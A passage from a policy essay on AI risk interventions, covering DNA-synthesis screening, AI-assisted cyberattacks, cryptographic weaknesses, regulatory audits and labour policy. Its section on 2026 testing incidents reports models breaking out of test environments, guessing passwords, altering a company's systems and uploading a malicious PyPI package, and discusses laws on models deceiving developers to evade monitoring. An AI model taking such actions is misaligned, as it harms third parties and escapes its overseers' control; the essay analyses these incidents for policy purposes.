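Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. They tested this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins. They warned the software makers before publishing, and most of the programs received updates. The updated programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the sequences judged most likely to work.

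A 2026 retest of four updated screening programs was encouraging (Horvitz, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the programs reliably detected redesigned sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), which exceeded what American guidelines asked for. Upgrades then improved the other two. Horvitz still calls for new screening methods, because the AI tools will keep improving.

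Technical design worked well here because a few software makers could repair a weakness for all of their customers. But the repair did nothing at suppliers that don't screen. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a watermark that Google DeepMind is also developing, which would help suppliers recognise AI-designed proteins. It would work only for proteins designed with a tool that adds the watermark.

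#### Binding rules

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three policies: voluntary guidance, which Britain currently has; conditions on public funding, which the United States has; and mandatory regulation, which the European Union is considering.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who is bound | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
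| United States | Policy of November 5, 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Bills in both chambers of Congress |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody | Ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Nobody yet | Agreement on the final text |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that also applied only to federally funded buyers. These buyers must now use certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, except for limited offline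 use.

A violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A large university would lose far more from this than from a $1 million fine, so it has a strong reason to supervise its own purchases.

The policy is much weaker against an attacker who pays privately. Even if every federally funded laboratory complied, a supplier with only private customers could still skip screening. Most of the protection therefore depends on suppliers deciding to screen all their customers once they have paid for the screening system. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who worked on the test orders, hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*.

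The experts quoted there generally see the policy as progress but identify other gaps. The policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that screening leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. NIST also has a great deal to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

Congress could close the largest gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January bill that would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. The heads of the major AI companies were among the signatories of a June open letter that also called for mandatory screening, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). Their support is good evidence that few in the AI industry oppose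 the idea, though AI companies can easily favour a rule that another industry would have to follow.

British ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, but The Star notes that Britain could achieve only so much without other major centres of DNA synthesis. The European proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and would also cover benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It was still before the legislature in April (European Parliamentary Research Service, *European biotech act*, 2026). EU ministers agreed on a related directive in June (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026), but the screening duties are in a separate regulation.

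Screening is partly a weakest-link problem, because a supplier in one country can ship DNA to another. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could check suppliers. As an alternative to diplomacy, Hopkins suggests that the United States make screening a condition of access to its market. Foreign suppliers might then screen everyone, since few would want to lose American customers. This could spread screening faster than a treaty, but it would not affect a supplier that never sells to Americans.

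Monrad and colleagues propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, which conflicts with transparency. Publishing each supplier's test results would embarrass careless suppliers into improving, but it would also show attackers which ones to order from. Regulators could instead see the individual results and publish only the totals.

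Domestic regulation should therefore be the main defence against AI-assisted biological weapons, and the most urgent step is to make screening compulsory for every supplier. Liability is a poor substitute because a supplier could never pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. Public health defences should back up the screening. Britain is already investing in them through an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)).

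### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

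The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This includes installing updates promptly, asking for proof of identity besides a password, limiting what each account can do, and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach.

#### Why ordinary defences still work

Cheaper attacks can do more total damage even if they are no more sophisticated. Suppose a criminal's attempt to break into a small company succeeds once in 100 tries and earns $20,000 when it does. Each attempt then earns $200 on average, so the criminal will not bother if it takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time. If AI reduces the cost to $20, the criminal can make a profit by attacking thousands of companies.

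If the companies improve their security so that only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, each attempt is worth $10, and the attacks lose money again even at the lower cost.

The NCSC's finding has limits. An agency sees only the attacks that someone notices, and the most skilful attacks are the least likely to be noticed. Governments that spy on one another also care less about cost than criminals do. The finding concerns what good practice would prevent and doesn't measure how many organisations follow it. A small clinic may have no security staff, and a company that saves money on security may expose its customers' data as well as its own.

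Governments can reduce the burden on users by requiring safer products. Since April 2024, for example, British law has banned manufacturers from selling consumer devices with the same default password on every unit. The ban makes users safer even if they never change their passwords.

#### Access limits and prosecution

Staged access can give defenders time, and Anthropic could close the accounts behind the 2025 attacks because the attackers were using its servers. But the NCSC found that attackers in 2026 were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Access limits can't stop attackers from using an open model, and resellers can replace closed accounts. Access limits therefore matter more for a new model that can find serious flaws than for the routine attacks the NCSC described.

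Prosecution can shut down a gang that attacks many victims, along with its servers. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell by 35 per cent in 2024, to about $814 million. Police action against major gangs probably contributed, as did victims' growing reluctance to pay. The Budapest Convention of 2001 helps police exchange evidence across borders, but Russia and China have not joined, and many attackers work from places where they have little fear of arrest.

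The main response to AI-assisted cyberattacks should be technical design, mostly better defences outside the AI model. Regulation should support it where buyers cannot judge a product's security or where one organisation's carelessness harms others. Access limits and prosecution are worthwhile, but neither would protect a company that does not fix known flaws.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

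Updates work when defenders can get them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). These weaknesses are a harder problem than a flaw in one program, which needs one repair, because they affect every program that relies on the same mathematics.

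The companies told the American government about the weaknesses first. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

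Secrecy makes sense for now, since publication would help attackers before anyone could switch. But it makes planning difficult, because a hospital cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. It also may not last, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third company or a foreign government could too.

#### How quickly to switch

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for planning such a change. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old system. Some of the data will be exposed if

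x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years and needs three years to switch to new encryption, and that attackers will be able to break its current encryption in six. The hospital is already late, because records it encrypts just before the switch must stay secret until 13 years from now. Even records encrypted today are at risk, since an attacker can copy them now and read them in six years, when they should still be secret.

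Switching in six months would greatly reduce the number of exposed records, but it could not protect any that an attacker had already copied. By contrast, digital signatures, which show that a software update is genuine, remain safe if everyone stops trusting the old system before attackers can break it (if y is less than z), because forging a signature does not require an earlier recording. The public does not yet know which of these uses the new weaknesses affect.

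#### Why the switch needs coordination

No organisation can complete the switch alone. A browser and a website must both support a new method before they can use it, and a bank may have to wait for the makers of its card terminals. Organisations also have to remove the old method, which many websites failed to do with export-grade encryption.

A few large companies can still upgrade the security of much of the internet. The network company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the traffic people sent through its network. Browser makers had turned it on by default, so most users did not have to choose it. Older equipment and digital signatures are taking longer to upgrade.

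Governments can help by setting deadlines and refusing to buy products that miss them. In 2025 the NCSC advised British organisations to complete their switch by 2035, which now looks far too late for sensitive systems. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switches forward to the first half of 2027.

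Rushing is also risky, because a badly installed replacement could introduce new flaws or cut off people with old devices. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Governments therefore have good reason to start with sensitive, long-lived data rather than demand that everyone switch at once.

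Technical design has to come first, because a law can't make a weak algorithm secure. Voluntary practice may be enough for browsers and cloud services, where a few companies can update the software almost everyone uses. Hospitals, utilities and small suppliers will probably need deadlines and money. Countries also need compatible standards, but each can begin without a treaty because it benefits from protecting its own systems.

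### Why the leading intervention differs

Biological weapons and cyberattacks differ most in what a defender can do after AI has helped the attacker. A software company can write a patch in days and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture, and people may die in the meantime. Preventing a biological attack therefore justifies more inconvenience than preventing a routine computer break-in.

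Prevention is also more practical in biology. The attacker has to obtain physical material, and relatively few companies sell synthetic DNA. Few customers need DNA from the most dangerous organisms, so suppliers can examine those orders closely. Someone attacking a computer needs no comparable material. The tools that help criminals find flaws also help defenders find and fix them, so restricting those tools could leave defenders worse off.

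These conclusions depend on the technology. If benchtop machines became common and easy to use without authorisation, suppliers would no longer be a chokepoint, and defence would have to rely more on disease monitoring, ventilation and vaccines. If AI began finding serious software flaws faster than anyone could repair them, ordinary security practice would no longer prevent most attacks, and limiting early access to the most capable models would become much more important.

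## Spotting and repairing a mismatch

Governments can count the laws they pass and the inspections they carry out more easily than they can find out whether anyone is safer as a result. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese separates activity (officials make rules), behaviour (companies comply) and outcome (the harm becomes rarer). A measure can produce plenty of activity without improving the outcome. New York City passed a law on hiring software and some employers published audits, but nobody knows whether applicants are treated more fairly.

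### Auditing a measure already in place

An audit should start with the harm and work backwards. Four numbers determine how much a measure reduces it:

reduction in harm = c × q × e × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of the harm that comes from people or systems the measure covers, q is the share of these that comply, e is the fraction of their harm that compliance prevents, and d is the share of the prevented harm that reappears elsewhere.

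Suppose a law makes chatbot operators block fraudulent messages. Hosted chatbots account for 60 per cent of AI-assisted fraud, 90 per cent of operators comply, and their filters stop half of the fraud. But 40 per cent of the fraud they stop returns through open-weight models. The total falls by

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.162

or about 16 per cent. The regulator could truthfully report 90 per cent compliance. Perfect compliance would raise the reduction only to 18 per cent, so hiring more inspectors would be a poor repair. Halving the amount that returns through open models would raise it to about 22 per cent.

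Setting q to 1 tests for a mismatch. If the reduction is still close to zero, the measure is mismatched. If it rises a lot, the measure suits the harm and the problem is enforcement.

Auditors will rarely know these numbers precisely, and the harm may have changed for unrelated reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes advice from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to use statistical controls for such factors. Comparing places with and without a rule can help when the harm stays local, as it mostly does with biased hiring. Auditors should also expect recorded incidents to rise after a reporting law takes effect, because people report more of them.

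The pattern of failure often suggests what went wrong:

| Problem | Sign | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | The people who comply are not the ones who could prevent the harm | Intrusion-software controls burdened defenders, while spyware companies could still get licences |
| Wrong stage | The harm occurs before the rule applies | The TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes no duty until someone publishes a fake image |
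| Wrong level of government | Another government controls the cause, or a higher law overrides the rule | Federal law overrode California's removal duty for election deepfakes |
| No enforcement | Nobody looks for breaches or can punish them | The government never checked the 2023 pledges to protect model weights |
| Harm moved elsewhere | The harm falls where the rule applies and rises where it does not | Buyers of strong encryption turned to foreign suppliers |

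The audit should also cover poor enforcement, which is not strictly a mismatch, because it produces the same disappointing outcome but needs a different repair.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Many AI rules apply only once a company releases a model. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Developers routinely run this kind of test before release.

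The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. An outside evaluator, Irregular, ran them for the developers. Anthropic's models worked without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard when testing what a model can do. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular also said the fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain.

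Google's Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used login details from public repositories to enter two others. Google says the model caused no damage and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service. It also altered that company's internal systems, according to a report cited in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

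Anthropic found four incidents, each involving a different model. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

#### Configuration error or misalignment

Google does not consider its incidents misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic also first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.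 Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

The two explanations suggest different repairs. Better training might make a model stop sooner, but 30 per cent is still far too high to rely on. Isolating the test from the internet would have worked regardless of how the model reasoned, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. Technical design should therefore come first, starting with isolation. But isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's separate breach of Hugging Face, where the agents reached the internet by exploiting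 a previously unknown flaw. Developers therefore also need monitoring that can stop a test midway.

Leaving disclosure to the companies did not work especially well. Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by late July. Google did not confirm its incidents until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

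#### The planned European investigations

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews account in which OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

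On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations may depend on an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a contained test (MLex, 2026).

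Some experts think the exemption protects the companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the act "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks that breach probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model OpenAI never released.

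The Commission disagrees. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that internal use alone can bring a system under the act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

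The Commission's reading is more persuasive for a model the company later sells than for one that never leaves its laboratory, but a break-in harms its victim either way. A clearer rule would end the exemption whenever a test reaches somebody else's system, and require secure containment beforehand.

The act's strongest penalties also suit this harm poorly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a sales restriction could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests regulators could instead restrict internet access until the company fixes the problem, which would act directly on the cause.

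#### How far American state laws reach internal use

California's SB 53 covers some risks that arise before a model is released. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a large developer's framework must address extensive internal use, including the possibility that a model will get around the company's oversight.

The reporting rules are narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three states define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates a materially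 greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the OpenAI breach met all of these conditions. Anthropic's incidents would probably not count as deception, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions. The New York and Illinois laws are also not yet in force.

A developer may need an investigation to tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about catastrophic risk, but a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of unexpected events, dangerous abilities and failed safeguards, even when nobody was hurt. They would keep sensitive details confidential and allow more time to report less urgent cases. They also warn that if a duty to report applies only to companies that assess their risks, some will assess less. The law would therefore also need to set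 a minimum standard for assessments.

### Job loss and concentrated power

None of the four interventions fits job loss well. If a customer service program works perfectly and its buyer lays off half its staff, there is no defect to repair and nobody has broken a rule. A legislature could ban the program, but customers would lose a better or cheaper service. Concentrated economic power poses a similar problem, because a company can gain it by making a product people want.

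Taxation, public spending and competition law may do more. They are also domestic law, but they deal with the distribution of money and market power rather than how a company builds or tests its AI.

Early studies differed on the size of the problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment in American payroll records among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies covered periods when AI was much less capable than it is now, so the Danish result offers limited reassurance.

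#### Taxation

Taxes can encourage companies to automate even when people would do the work more cheaply. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but software and equipment at only about 5 per cent. Suppose a task costs $50,000 before tax if a person does it and $55,000 if software does. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on software, the company would pay $62,500 for the person and $57,750 for the software, so it chooses the software.

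A tax on automation would reduce this gap, but officials would have to distinguish software that replaces workers from software that helps them, and many products do both. The tax could also discourage improvements that lower prices. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) concluded from an economic model that such a tax is worthwhile only until the workers who can no longer change occupation retire. Cutting taxes on wages instead would not require a definition of automation, but the government would need to find the money elsewhere.

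#### Public spending

Governments can also pay for retraining or give people money directly. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. On average, the programmes had little effect in the first year but did better after two or three years, especially those that offered training. That is a long wait for someone who has lost a salary, and by then AI may have changed the occupation they trained for.

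Cash arrives faster and does not require officials to guess which jobs will survive. Critics worry that it discourages work. In a large American trial by Vivalt and colleagues (2024), low-income people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. The reduction was modest, and some participants may have used the time well. But the trial did not study an economy in which many people had lost their jobs at once, or the taxes needed to support them.

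#### Competition law

Competition law can stop a powerful company from shutting out its rivals. In December 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission began investigating a Meta policy that would keep competing AI assistants off WhatsApp but leave Meta's own available. The Commission opened a separate case on Google's AI services five days later.

These cases concern how the companies behaved. European law does not forbid a company from being dominant, so it may do little about one that leads because it can afford the most chips. Investigations are also slow. The fixed rules of the EU's Digital Markets Act were meant to deal with large platforms more quickly, but another law firm, Macfarlanes, says they appear ill-equipped for the range of problems in AI.

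People also disagree about whether more competition would make AI safer. It could spread power and give customers alternatives to a careless developer, but it could also put more pressure on each developer to release models quickly. Governments could also widen access by funding computing power for universities and smaller companies, although much of the money would go to the few companies that already dominate chip supply.

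### Combining and sequencing interventions

A mismatched measure does not always need replacing, because a second measure may supply what it lacks. Gunningham and Grabosky (1998) developed this idea for environmental policy in *Smart Regulation*. They argue for combining policies that make up for one another's weaknesses, and for using insurers, lenders and campaign groups when a government cannot do everything itself. They also favour starting with the least intrusive measure likely to work and moving to stronger ones if it fails. But they warn against using every available policy, because some policies conflict with each other.

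#### Pairs that help each other

Information improves almost any other measure. Incident reports help engineers repair a system, legislators judge whether a rule is working, and insurers set premiums. Minimum safety rules also work well alongside liability, because they can deter companies that could not pay damages.

A useful response to the testing incidents would combine isolated test environments, a legal duty to use them, and confidential reports when they fail. The duty would cover developers that might otherwise save money on containment, and the reports would show whether the duty was strict enough.

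#### Pairs that undercut each other

Gunningham and Grabosky identify a conflict between prescribing a technology and taxing pollution. A tax lets each factory find its cheapest way to pollute less, but a factory that must install particular equipment loses that choice. Similarly, strict liability would give an AI developer less reason to look for better safeguards if another law specified which ones to use.

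Liability can also discourage honesty, because a company that expects a victim's lawyers to read its incident reports may investigate less thoroughly. Keeping the reports out of court would encourage candour but might deprive victims of evidence. One compromise is to protect only the company's analysis and let a court see the underlying records.

Competition law could obstruct a voluntary slowdown, because rivals that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it even if their motive is safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed the idea. Governments could authorise a limited agreement, but they would need to stop the companies from using it to keep out new competitors.

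#### When a voluntary practice should become law

When interventions are combined, their order sometimes matters. A legislature that acts before anyone knows which precautions work may require a poor method, but if it waits too long, careless companies can profit from skipping a precaution that careful ones have already shown to be practical.

A voluntary practice is ready to become law when there is good evidence that it works, an inspector can check it, and companies that refuse to adopt it endanger other people. DNA-synthesis screening meets all three conditions. An inspector can only partly check published safety frameworks, because their quality is hard to judge. Yet CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how they are becoming a common legal requirement in American states.

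A legislature could require now that security tests run in environments isolated from the internet, since an inspector can easily check for a connection. It could make exceptions for tests that need a connection and have other safeguards. Better monitoring methods could stay voluntary for longer. Irregular is preparing a paper on best practices for containment, and Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. If these practices prevent further break-ins, the legislature could make them mandatory later.

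### The case for waiting

Some people would wait to make rules until the harms are better understood. Early rules risk making a poor method compulsory, and they can be hard for small companies to follow. In Colorado and the European Union, companies and regulators also prepared for rules that lawmakers then replaced or postponed.

Waiting also has value when new evidence could change the decision. Suppose a rule would cost $20 million a year and prevent half of a harm that is either $100 million a year or zero. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the harm is real, the rule prevents $15 million of harm a year on average, less than it costs. If a year of research would settle the question, the government should wait and adopt the rule only if the harm is real.

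At a 60 per cent chance, the rule would prevent an average of $30 million in harm a year. If the government could easily repeal the rule later, waiting a year would lose an expected $10 million. The case for waiting is even weaker if the harm is irreversible.

This makes it more reasonable to wait on an automation tax than on containing security tests. Job losses usually develop over months or years, the evidence is still disputed, and a badly designed tax could do lasting damage to useful investment. Governments can collect better employment data and prepare support for workers in the meantime.

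The harm from security tests has already happened several times, and the basic precaution is cheap. After the Meta incident, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) argued that the United States "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The letter is right about basic containment and disclosure, though more detailed testing standards could reasonably take longer.

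Waiting also produces evidence only if somebody collects it, so a legislature that postpones other rules should first require incident reports. Otherwise it will depend on what companies choose to disclose and what journalists discover, as it did with Google's break-ins.
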